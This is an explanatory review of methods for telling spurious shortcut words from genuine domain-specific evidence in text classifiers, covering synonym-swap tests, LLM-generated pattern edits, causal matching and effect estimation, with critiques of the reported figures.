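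The method starts from pivots, which are words common in both domains, such as "excellent". From unlabelled texts in both domains, it learns which other words tend to appear with each pivot. "Excellent" might often appear with "delicious" in restaurant reviews and with "sturdy" in kitchen reviews. The method represents "delicious" and "sturdy" partly by this shared link to "excellent", so a classifier that has learned from labelled restaurant reviews that "delicious" is praise can also treat "sturdy" as praise.

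This method does not discard a word just because it is rare elsewhere, and it addresses the missing vocabulary that lowers accuracy in a new domain. But it does not identify spurious words. If Spielberg's films mostly get good reviews, his name will tend to appear near "excellent", and the method may link it to "sturdy" and "delicious" as another sign of praise.

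## Can rewording a text without changing its meaning separate them?

Another test, which uses only one dataset, rewords a text without changing its meaning and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. If it does, the model must have relied on the wording. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BERT model trained on film reviews. One review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

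The replacement test in the earlier definitions swaps "delicious" for "bland" and checks whether the correct label changes. Rewording might instead swap "delicious" for "tasty", which should leave the correct label the same, so a change in the prediction reflects how the model handles the two words. A model that has learned "delicious" as praise should treat "tasty" in much the same way, even if neither word appears in a kettle review. The test could therefore clear domain-specific words that a comparison of datasets wrongly flags.

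Rewording can separate spurious words from domain-specific evidence only if the label depends on meaning alone. Morris and colleagues mention the task of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The assumption is more reasonable for sentiment and toxicity, although a rude word and its polite synonym may not be equally toxic.

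### Replacing suspected words with synonyms

Wang and colleagues use this idea in the third step of their method, which filters the suspect words that remain after they compare datasets. They look for synonyms of each suspect in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense, in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The vectors are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. They accept a neighbour as a synonym if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

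They then collect every text that contains the suspect and make a copy for each synonym, with the synonym in its place. The model classifies the originals and the copies, and the researchers compare its accuracy:

difference = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the reworded texts

If the difference is smaller than a cut-off δ, the method removes the word from the list of suspected shortcuts and treats it as genuine domain-specific evidence. Otherwise the word stays on the list. For example, a model might correctly label 96% of the reviews containing "delicious" before the swaps and 94% after them. With δ set at five percentage points, "delicious" would be removed. The paper doesn't report the value of δ it used. A higher value removes more words, both genuine and spurious.

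Two of its examples show the step working roughly as intended. In one, a customer complains that a product bought to keep homemade bread fresh let it go stale. BERT correctly classified the review as negative, but replacing the first "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction to positive. In the other, a favourable review of a television remote also mentions a remote-control app on the reviewer's iPhone. Changing "iPhone" to "ipod" made the prediction negative.

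Neither replacement changes the customer's opinion of the product, so the model's prediction shouldn't have changed. But an iPod is a different device from an iPhone, and "keep loaf I made fresh" is not normal English, so the swaps preserve the label better than the meaning or grammar. The label is what matters for a sentiment classifier, but the odd phrasing could also have contributed to the changed prediction in the "bread" example.

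The synonym step helped most where the comparison of datasets had done worst. The table shows the share of the top 50 suspected shortcuts that human annotators confirmed, before and after the synonym step.

| Dataset | Before the synonym step | After the synonym step |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of confirmed shortcuts rose from 2 to 16 on SST-2 and from 15 to 28 on Yelp. The step must have removed many genuine words from the list, since lower-ranked suspects took their places. The kitchen result can't show whether the step helps, because annotators had already confirmed all 50 words. Even after all three steps, 34 of the 50 suspects in SST-2's film reviews were not confirmed as shortcuts, so a developer who deleted the whole list would lose more useful words than spurious ones.

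These shares also leave out the spurious words that the step cleared by mistake. Wang and colleagues could look for such misses in only one task, telling surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The dataset contained few female surgeons and few male physicians, to encourage models to rely on gender. It came with a list of 12 gendered words that a good model should ignore, and nine of them were among the method's top 50 suspected words. That is a good result, but it measures the whole method rather than this step alone, and a planted bias this strong is easier to find than one that comes from a director's reputation.

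Some of the confirmed words are doubtful too. The list for film reviews includes "recycled", which is usually a complaint about a plot. The list for Yelp includes "watering", which in restaurant reviews probably comes from "mouth-watering". If so, it is domain-specific praise, much like "delicious". WordNet lists "irrigate" as a synonym for the verb "water", and a swap like that might well confuse a classifier.

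### Why a genuine word can fail

The synonym step relies on the model having learned the synonym as well as the original word. The restaurant reviews used to train a model may contain "delicious" thousands of times and "toothsome" hardly ever. Suppose the model is 96% accurate on reviews containing "delicious", and that its accuracy is 95% when "tasty" replaces the word, 90% with "scrumptious", 88% with "delectable" and 60% with "toothsome". The average over the four synonyms is about 83%, a drop of 13 points. Without "toothsome" the average would be 91%, a drop of five points. One rare synonym could therefore determine whether "delicious" looks spurious.

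Research on adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for small edits that fool a model, suggests that this is a real problem. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four such programs that attack BERT by swapping words. One of them, TextFooler, takes its synonyms from the same adjusted word vectors as Wang and colleagues, who also adopted its threshold of 0.5. On Yelp reviews, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while their replacements occurred a median of 19 times.

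The new words also tended to be associated with the wrong label. Of the original words, 73% had their highest relative frequency in the review's correct class, compared with 45% of their replacements. A genuine word can therefore fail the test because its synonym has an accidental correlation of its own.

To find out how much unfamiliar words mattered, Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of the reviews with important words replaced by their neighbours. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell from 90% to 30%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 97%. Many of the original failures apparently occurred because the model hadn't learned the substitute words, not because it relied particularly on the words they replaced.

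However, TextFooler searches for the most damaging swaps, whereas Wang and colleagues average over all the synonyms they find. The model probably handles their typical synonym better than TextFooler's choices, so these figures show how the test can go wrong but not how often. The risk is greater in their Yelp experiment, because the model learned sentiment from the film sentences in SST-2, not from labelled restaurant reviews. It may have learned "delicious" only from BERT's general pre-training, and its rarer synonyms less well. For the same reason, the model can't have learned from restaurant labels to rely on a confirmed word such as "burgers".

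Rewording also fails because many of the "synonyms" mean something else. TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" in one favourable film review and "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction" in another. A classifier that switches to negative at "baffling" is responding to the word's meaning. But the synonym step compares the new prediction with the old label, so it would count the switch as an error and make "riveting" look like a shortcut.

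When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a passage, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They wanted an average of at least 4, so after further surveys they raised the word-similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. They also raised the similarity threshold for whole sentences and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp then fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. When they removed only the stricter word threshold, the rate rose back to 74.6%. Most of BERT's apparent sensitivity to synonyms thus came from word pairs that people would not accept as synonyms.

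Dictionary synonyms have a different weakness, which is that they often match a sense of the word other than the one used in the review. WordNet, for example, lists every sense of a word. Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 100 swaps from each program as bare pairs of words, and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. For a program that used WordNet, 21% of the bare pairs had an average rating better than "somewhat agree", compared with only 13% of the swaps shown in context.

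The synonym step only requires that replacing "bread" with "loaf" leave the verdict unchanged, which is a looser condition than keeping the exact meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a human check of this looser condition. Annotators predicted the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap that had fooled a model. Their prediction stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the altered versions that the researchers had constructed to be vulnerable to the swap. These results are much better than the ratings for meaning. But if 15% of swaps really changed the sentiment, even a perfect classifier would lose 15 points of accuracy in the synonym step, enough to make a genuine word look like a shortcut under many cut-offs.

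A threshold of 0.9 would remove most of the false synonyms but leave many words with no synonyms. A developer could instead keep a looser threshold and ignore swaps whose replacement is rare in the training data. Reporting the result for each synonym separately would show whether one odd word, such as "toothsome", caused the whole drop.

### Why a spurious word can pass

A rewording test fails to detect a spurious word if the word's synonyms have the same accidental correlation. If researchers collect abusive posts from arguments about sport, "football" and "soccer" may both predict abuse. Replacing one with the other then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test wrongly classes "football" as genuine evidence. This is likely whenever the correlation comes from a topic, because synonyms almost always share a topic.

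Rewording is more likely to expose a shortcut when the correlation is tied to a single word. When Chew and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their filtered Amazon reviews, "movie" became negative but "film" hardly changed. Replacing "movie" with "film" in a favourable review would probably have exposed the shortcut. But the test would miss the shortcut if the model generalised from the word to its synonyms, which is normally an advantage.

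Names are harder still because they have no synonyms. The paper doesn't explain what happens when none of the three sources offers a replacement for a suspect word. "iPhone" and "ipod" suggest that a related item sometimes serves as a synonym, so "Spielberg" might be replaced with another director. This changes the meaning of the sentence, but the test is fair as long as the reviewer's verdict stays the same. The prediction may not change if the new director's films are equally admired, while "Seagal" may change it because that name has a bad reputation of its own. A name with no link to either label, like the random ones that Eshuijs and colleagues used with GPT-2, would be a better choice.

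Wang and colleagues' choice of accuracy as the measure can also hide a shortcut. Take the 50 invented Spielberg reviews, of which 45 are positive, and a model that labels all 50 positive. Its accuracy is 90%. With an unknown director's name instead, the model might correctly recognise the five hostile reviews but misjudge five favourable ones that are mildly worded. Its accuracy would again be 90%, and the difference would be zero, even though the name had decided ten of the 50 predictions. Counting changed predictions would avoid this problem:

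share changed = predictions that differ after the swap / all swapped texts

### Proposing patterns with a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid lists of synonyms by having a language model rewrite whole sentences. Their method, UNMASK, first searches for suspicious patterns, so it doesn't need a list of them in advance or a second dataset. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is old by 2026 standards, 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it proposed up to five patterns that recurred in the texts but seemed unnecessary for the task.

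It also wrote each pattern as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one rule for MultiNLI (MNLI) returns true if the second sentence contains any of 21 negative words, such as "never" or "don't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against the texts they were based on, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Of 625 proposed patterns for MNLI, 172 remained after the checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

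Ravuru and Srivastava next filtered the patterns statistically. They ran every rule on the 5,000 texts and used Fisher's exact test on 70% of them to look for patterns linked to a label. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a link at least as strong. They corrected for the number of tests and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. A pattern had to pass again on the other 30% of the texts. They also discarded patterns that matched more than 90% of the texts with a given label, since these might define the label. They ranked the rest by odds ratio, by how many texts with the label matched, and by how well the pattern predicted the label, and kept ten.

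The search can find patterns that word counts miss. On CivilComments, the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to a label were all insults. GPT-4o's patterns also included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked in the data.

But neither the search nor the statistics can separate spurious patterns from genuine ones. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran these two stages on RewardBench2, a collection of answers from AI systems with a preferred answer for each request. In the safety section, the strongest pattern was a refusal in reply to a request involving personal information, which had an odds ratio of 161 for the preferred answer. They present it as one of several spurious correlations. But refusing to reveal someone's personal information may be why the answer was better, in which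 case the refusal is genuine evidence that matters mainly for requests of this kind.

### Editing the patterns out

The third stage tests whether a trained model uses the patterns. After the screening, GPT-4o edits each sampled text to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. Its instructions forbid just replacing a listed word with a synonym that the rule doesn't list. The rule then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

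For each accepted edit, the researchers measure the shift in the model's probability for the label that the pattern predicts:

Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)

They conclude that the model uses the pattern if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level. For MNLI, this test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the shifts for BERT.

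| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | used | used |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | used | not confirmed |
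| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | used | not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model. Their evidence for this is weak. The average shift of −7.4 points on BERT is larger than the shifts for two patterns that they did confirm. What differs is the number of edited pairs. The test statistic is

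t = d × √n

where d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. With d at 0.316 and 27 pairs, t is 1.64, which is not significant. The same d with 75 pairs would give 2.74, which would pass. By the researchers' own estimate, their test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. BERT may well use the pattern.

The results for RoBERTa are better evidence that a pattern can correlate with a label without the model using it as a shortcut. When the pattern with "there" and "no" was edited in 78 pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a contradiction fell by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's barely changed.

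This comparison also helps with a more serious worry, that the edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept it. These included 49 of 50 for CivilComments but only 45 of 50 for MNLI, where some edits had softened a contradiction, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". The five MNLI failures were borderline, and a more lenient reviewer might have accepted them all. If 10% of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a model that classified every pair correctly would lower its probability of contradiction by about 10 points on average, which is more than some of the confirmed shifts. But RoBERTa would have reacted to such errors too, so they can't explain why BERT's probabilities shifted and RoBERTa's didn't. They could explain part of the effect for the patterns that shifted both models' probabilities.

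The rules are also less strict than the instructions. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the second states that neither may, because no one knows how to build them that way. GPT-4o changed the second sentence to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed as having removed the negation. If BERT treats "cannot" like "can't", this edit leaves the shortcut in place, and the measured shift is too small.

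### Opinion words and insults

All 13 sentiment patterns that were frequent enough to test passed the rewording test. The average shift was −0.26 points for the five patterns on SST-2 and −0.67 points for the eight on IMDB. This result was correct, because the patterns were lists of opinion words such as "superb" and "excellent". "Delicious" would probably pass in restaurant reviews for the same reason.

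Ravuru and Srivastava give two conflicting explanations for the result. In the main text, they write that sentiment words correlate with the label because these words express what the task measures. In an appendix, they write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. A classifier that gets 92% of IMDB reviews right can hardly be ignoring "terrible" and "excellent". The edits are a more likely explanation. To remove "superb" from a favourable review and keep it favourable, GPT-4o has to express the praise in other words, and BERT recognises those too. The small shift shows that BERT didn't depend on the particular words removed, although it probably used them.

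The experiment doesn't show that the method would catch "Spielberg", because none of the patterns was a name. If someone supplied the name, the edit would be simple, and the predictions of a model that relied on it should shift. But the search might never find it. A name that appears in 0.3% of reviews would occur in about 15 of the 5,000 sampled texts, and a batch of 40 would seldom contain it more than once. GPT-4o is instructed to look for patterns that appear in at least a few of the texts in a batch. Yet names that appeared in about 0.3% of reviews were enough to mislead GPT-2 in the experiments of Eshuijs and colleagues. The sentiment results also come from a single training run of one kind of model.

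On CivilComments, the method confirmed all ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa. When GPT-4o edited out mentions of racial, religious and other groups, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 43 to 52 points. These mentions are plausible shortcuts, since naming a group is not abuse. But the largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is arguably what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" makes a review negative.

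The method therefore cleared genuine words in one task but flagged them as spurious in another. Other patterns may have caused part of the shift, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the rest, BERT still failed on nine of the ten patterns, including derogatory terms but not interjections.

The difference probably lies in how easily an editor can express the same label in other words. A favourable review without "superb" can still contain plenty of familiar praise, but a toxic comment without insults has to be abusive by implication, which toxicity classifiers often fail to recognise. The reworded comment may also be milder than the original, even if a reviewer would still call it toxic. A large shift could therefore reflect a real weakness in recognising implied abuse without making "idiot" a spurious word. Deleting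 "idiot" from the training data would remove good evidence and wouldn't help the model recognise implied abuse.

### Changing one thing at a time

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that editing a text to remove a pattern also changes some of its other properties. For example, reducing the number of words two sentences share means paraphrasing one of them. The paraphrase may contain rarer words or more complicated grammar, so a model may become less certain for reasons unrelated to the overlap. They also note that when an edit removes several patterns together, Δp is an upper limit on what each contributes. The Nepal edit removed four patterns at once, so its shift can count towards all four.

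The other limit they state is that topics and writing styles are hard to write as rules in code. The search therefore misses the stylistic shortcuts to which Llama models were most vulnerable in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

To check for side effects, one could paraphrase the same texts just as heavily but leave the pattern in. If Δp were about as large for these paraphrases, the rewriting itself would probably be the cause. Stricter control over the edits also helps. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model may change only the shortcut and must leave even awkward phrasing alone. It can also mark an edit as impossible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then judges the result, and automatic checks reject a rewrite if the gendered words don't match the intended change or if its length is outside 0.75 to 1.30 times that of the original.

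Such checks are practical because the researchers know the shortcut in advance and gendered words are easy to list. A developer could write similar checks for a director's name in a few minutes. "Delicious" is harder to test because any replacement that keeps the verdict must also be praise, and the result again depends on how well the model has learned the new word.

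## Can matched sentences show whether a word affects the label?

Rewording tests need a person or a language model to write new versions of a text, while another approach compares texts that people have already written. Doctors measure a medicine's effect with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who takes it, so the two groups differ on average only in the treatment. The equivalent for a word would be to insert it into randomly chosen reviews and have people label them all again, which isn't feasible for thousands of words. Researchers therefore borrow from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates effects without a trial. They pair a text that contains the word with a similar text that doesn't, and compare the labels.

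### Matching reviews that might have contained the word

*Feature Selection as Causal Inference* (Paul, 2017) gives an example in which fast-food restaurants get worse reviews than other restaurants, so "drive-thru" predicts a negative label although it expresses no opinion. The type of restaurant is a confounder, meaning it influences both the wording and the label and so creates a correlation between them. A fair test would compare fast-food reviews that mention the drive-thru with fast-food reviews that don't.

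Paul finds such pairs without having to name the confounder. He trains a logistic regression for each word to estimate a propensity score, the probability that a review would contain the word given its other words:

propensity = P(word occurs | all other words in the review)

A review that mentions burgers and a queue of cars has a high propensity for "drive-thru" whether or not the word occurs. Paul pairs each review that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar score. He then applies McNemar's test, which in its standard form is

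χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the review with the word is negative, and c is the number in which only the other review is negative. Paul instead describes counting all the negative reviews with the word and all the positive reviews without it. If he calculated it that way, the test could mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews with a word are negative, and so are 80 of their 100 matches. The word makes no difference, so b equals c and the standard statistic is zero. The counts Paul describes would be 80 and 20, which give a highly significant statistic of 36.

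One of his collections contained reviews of doctors, in which "said" correlated more strongly with the negative label than "horrible" did. Patients used "said" mostly when complaining about receptionists or missing records. A chi-squared test, which measures only correlation, ranked "said" fifth among all words. Matching lowered the word to tenth, so it removed only part of the confounding.

Paul also trained sentiment classifiers on increasing numbers of the highest-ranked words and averaged the F1 scores. Matching beat the chi-squared test by an average of 0.021 on reviews from the same collection and 0.053 on reviews from another. Most of the 0.053 gain came from the classifier trained on film reviews. For the other classifiers, the difference on another collection ranged from −0.005 to 0.030.

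The method needs a separate model for every word, so Paul dropped all words that appeared in less than 0.5% of the texts, which would include many directors' names. *Causal Feature Selection* (2020) extends the approach with dimensionality reduction, which compresses the word counts into fewer numbers. Paul suggested matching texts by the similarity of their content instead, and Wang and Culotta took up that idea.

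### Finding the nearest context

Wang and Culotta start with the words that have large weights in a logistic regression, since these are the ones that could harm its predictions. For each sentence containing such a word, they delete the word and keep up to five words on either side. BERT turns this context into a list of numbers. They then search the sentences that lack the word for the context with the highest cosine similarity to the first, after deleting the middle word there too.

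The nearest match for "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was "it's rare to see a movie that". The first came from a positive sentence (label 1) and the second from a negative one (label −1), so the difference was 2. The match for "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" was "it works under the direction of kevin". Both labels were 1, so the difference was 0.

The average of these differences is the word's estimated average treatment effect (ATE):

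ATE(w) = (1/N) × Σ (label of sentence with w − label of its match)

N is the number of sentences that contain w. The result lies between −2 and 2. Four invented matches for each word illustrate the calculation.

| Match | "Refreshing" | Its match | Difference | "Spielberg" | Its match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
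| 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | | | 0 |

### Why the average is not enough

In real film reviews, Wang and Culotta found genuine and spurious words with very similar average effects. Poor matches could produce this result. Of the 50 invented Spielberg reviews, 45 are positive, so their average label is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8. If every match differed only in the name, the matches would also average 0.8 and the estimated effect would be zero. But if the dataset contains nothing similar, the "nearest" sentence is little better than a random one. Random sentences from a balanced dataset have an average label of zero, so the estimated effect would be 0.8. "Delicious", with 54 positive reviews out of 60, would also get 0.8, because with such poor matches the estimate only measures a word's correlation with the label, not its effect on it.

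Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to sort words, rather than texts, into spurious and genuine. Its inputs include the word's average effect, the effect calculated from only the five closest matches, several measures of how similar the matches are, and the word's original weight. People labelled the training words by hand, 264 for the film reviews and 219 for the Kindle reviews, but only 113 for the toxic comments and 117 for the toxic tweets.

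The researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the word classifier rates a randomly chosen genuine word as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen spurious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the last column of the table, the word classifier was trained on the other dataset for the same task, for example on Kindle reviews when it was tested on film reviews.

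| Words tested | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These are moderate results on a hard problem, since every word in the test was a strong predictor of the label. A developer who used the Kindle classifier would still see a spurious word ranked above a genuine one in about a third of such pairs. With so few words, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so the apparent improvements after transfer may be chance. (Wang and Culotta write that the tweets transferred worst, but their table shows that the toxic comments did.)

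The measures of match quality were very informative. In the classifier for film reviews, with all inputs on the same scale, average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the average effect. A close match makes the estimated effect more trustworthy, but that alone doesn't explain why close matches should point to genuine words. Perhaps opinion words tend to occur in stock phrases, such as "it's ___ to see a movie that", while names and topics occur in more specific contexts. If so, the classifier has partly learned to distinguish between kinds of words, which is useful but isn't evidence of a causal effect.

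### How domain-specific words fare

Matching has a clear advantage over comparing datasets because all the sentences come from one domain. The absence of "delicious" from kettle reviews therefore doesn't matter. Restaurant reviews contain many phrases like "the pasta was ___", some completed with "bland" or "cold", so sentences with "delicious" should have close matches with the opposite label.

A genuine word that is rare within its own domain is more likely to fail the matched-sentence test. Wang and Culotta trace many of their errors to words that occurred too rarely to have good matches. The film reviews provided only about 24 matched sentences per word. More matches are not always enough, though. The Kindle reviews provided about 92 per word but had the lowest within-dataset AUC.

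Transfer can also cause the word classifier to treat domain-specific evidence as spurious. When trained on Kindle reviews, it ranked "visceral" and "intelligent" among the five most spurious words for film reviews. Both words can be praise for a film, and few people would use "visceral" to praise an e-book.

Even a very similar context can leave a confounder uncontrolled. Suppose a sentence in a favourable review says only that Spielberg directed the film, and its match comes from a hostile review of another director's film. The labels differ by 2 because the films differ in quality, which the ten surrounding words may not indicate. If Spielberg's films are better than average, this will happen repeatedly, and his name will have a positive average effect however many sentences the developer collects.

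Words whose meaning depends on their neighbours cause the opposite error, because their effects can cancel out in the average. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is favourable in a remark about someone's funny jokes but not in "This movie is a joke". If half of the matches give a difference of 2 and the other half −2, the average is zero, and "joke" looks as irrelevant as a director's name. The same could happen to "unpredictable" in a dataset that mixes films and cars.

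### When other words already settle the label

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identified another reason why genuine words can have small effects in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*. If the sentence is "This movie is excellent and marvelous", a sentence that matches everything except "excellent" will still contain "marvelous" and be positive. They estimated the effects of sentiment words in Kindle reviews and grouped the results by the number of words with the same sentiment minus the number with the opposite sentiment in the rest of the sentence. Their labels are 0 and 1, so the largest possible effect is 1.

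| Surplus of words with the same sentiment | Average effect, positive words | Average effect, negative words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

The effect was less than half as large with a surplus of three as with no surplus. A developer who kept only words with effects above a fixed threshold might discard "delicious" because diners who use it also tend to write "wonderful".

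Cheng and colleagues propose to rank words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Let a be the probability that a sentence is positive with the word in it, and b the probability for the same sentence without the word. If the word never makes any sentence more negative, the two scores are

PN = 1 − b/a

PS = 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − b)

The three invented contexts below suggest that this is only a partial remedy.

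| Rest of the sentence | a | b | Effect (a − b) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Already full of praise | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Already hostile | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

In each one-sided context, one score stays high while the other shrinks with the effect. But for a positive word, the algorithm averages PN over positive sentences and PS over negative ones. Sentences full of praise are nearly all positive, so they contribute their low PN, and hostile sentences contribute their low PS. The combined score is therefore diluted in much the same way as the average effect.

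The method still did well in experiments. To test how well it identified words, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label the words and then checked its labels. On the film sentences of SST-2, the method's AUC was above 0.8 with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and the methods based on average effects scored clearly lower. Cheng and colleagues then trained sentiment classifiers to represent a sentence similarly when a suspected spurious word is missing and differently when a genuine word is missing. The table gives BERT's accuracy on a new dataset, where "Food" is a collection of food reviews. "Matching" is their version of Wang and Culotta's method, which they describe as using the estimated effects, without mentioning the word classifier.

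| Training → test | Ordinary BERT | Matching | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food → IMDB | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Food → SST-2 | 74.8% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| IMDB → Food | 84.1% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 83.9% | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| SST-2 → Food | 81.3% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 83.0% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

Matching improved accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and the new scores added another 1.1. The gains are consistent but small, and they don't show which kind of word was responsible. A classifier can do better in a new domain because it no longer relies on spurious words, or because it relies less on domain-specific praise and more on words like "excellent" that work in any domain.

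The formulas also depend on the assumption that a word pushes the label in only one direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation breaks this assumption, since adding "delicious" after "not" makes a review more negative. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) explains that without such an assumption, data can in general only narrow the two probabilities to a range. For example, if "unpredictable" turns as many texts positive as negative and a method can't tell the contexts apart, a and b are both 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of necessity of zero, but the true value could be anything from zero to one.

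### Necessity inside the model

In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2025) apply necessity and sufficiency to the numbers in BERT's last layer instead of to words. They train the model so that these numbers (128 for most datasets) vary as independently as possible. They then switch off one number at a time and observe how the prediction changes. Finally, they retrain the output layer to favour the numbers that seem necessary and sufficient for the right label, giving extra weight to the groups of texts that the first model misclassified.

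Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 70.7% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 75.2% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points. The method did not need a list of suspect words. But the causal part may have contributed little to the improvement. On Yelp reviews where style had been planted as a shortcut, making the numbers independent and reweighting the texts raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 87.0%, and adding the causal part raised it to 88.7%. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, so that last gain could be partly chance.

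The method also doesn't show whether any particular word is spurious, because one number in the last layer may reflect "delicious", "Spielberg" and much else. It estimates necessity from the model's own predictions, so a number that reflects a director's name can look necessary just because the model relies on it.

### Estimating an effect without close matches

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, avoid searching for matching sentences. They train a classifier g and ask how its prediction changes when the word is added or removed, which measures the effect that the classifier has learned. Because this can include spurious correlation, they add a correction based on the classifier's errors:

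effect = average of [g(with word) − g(without word)] + average of [weight × (label − g(text))]

The weights should make texts with and without the word comparable. Traditionally, a text that contains the word gets a weight of 1/propensity. This weight becomes very large when the word is very unexpected in its context, as "kill" would be in a comment about a happy event. With a propensity of 1%, a single comment gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the result. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, because hardly any texts of that kind contain the word.

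Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to produce the weights directly, using the Riesz representation theorem. Among comments containing "kill", the network gave weights below 2 to two examples whose other words were also violent or about terrorism, and weights of about 6 to two examples where "kill" was less expected.

To check the estimates, they put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of comments and altered the labels so that the true effect was known. With a true effect of 50 percentage points and very little overlap (1%), the error with BERT was 47 points for the propensity method, 20 for the classifier's own learned effect and 1.4 for the new method. With DistilBERT, the new method's error was almost 16 points, hardly better than the 17 points for the learned effect. The accuracy of an estimate can thus depend on the language model used, and it can't be checked this way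 for a real word, because the true effect is unknown.

In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) extended this method and applied it to "love" in film reviews. Reviews containing the word were positive 18.4 percentage points more often, but the word's estimated effect was only 2.9 points. They consider this small effect realistic because many reviewers use the word for something other than the film, such as characters who fall in love or the title *Love Actually*. They also counted "beloved" and "thriller-lover" as occurrences of the word.

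Paul's matching method, by contrast, had placed "love" among the five most significant words for film reviews. The two results are compatible, since a small effect can be statistically significant in a large collection. But a developer who sorted words by effect size would probably discard "love", even though "I loved this" is very clear evidence of a positive review.

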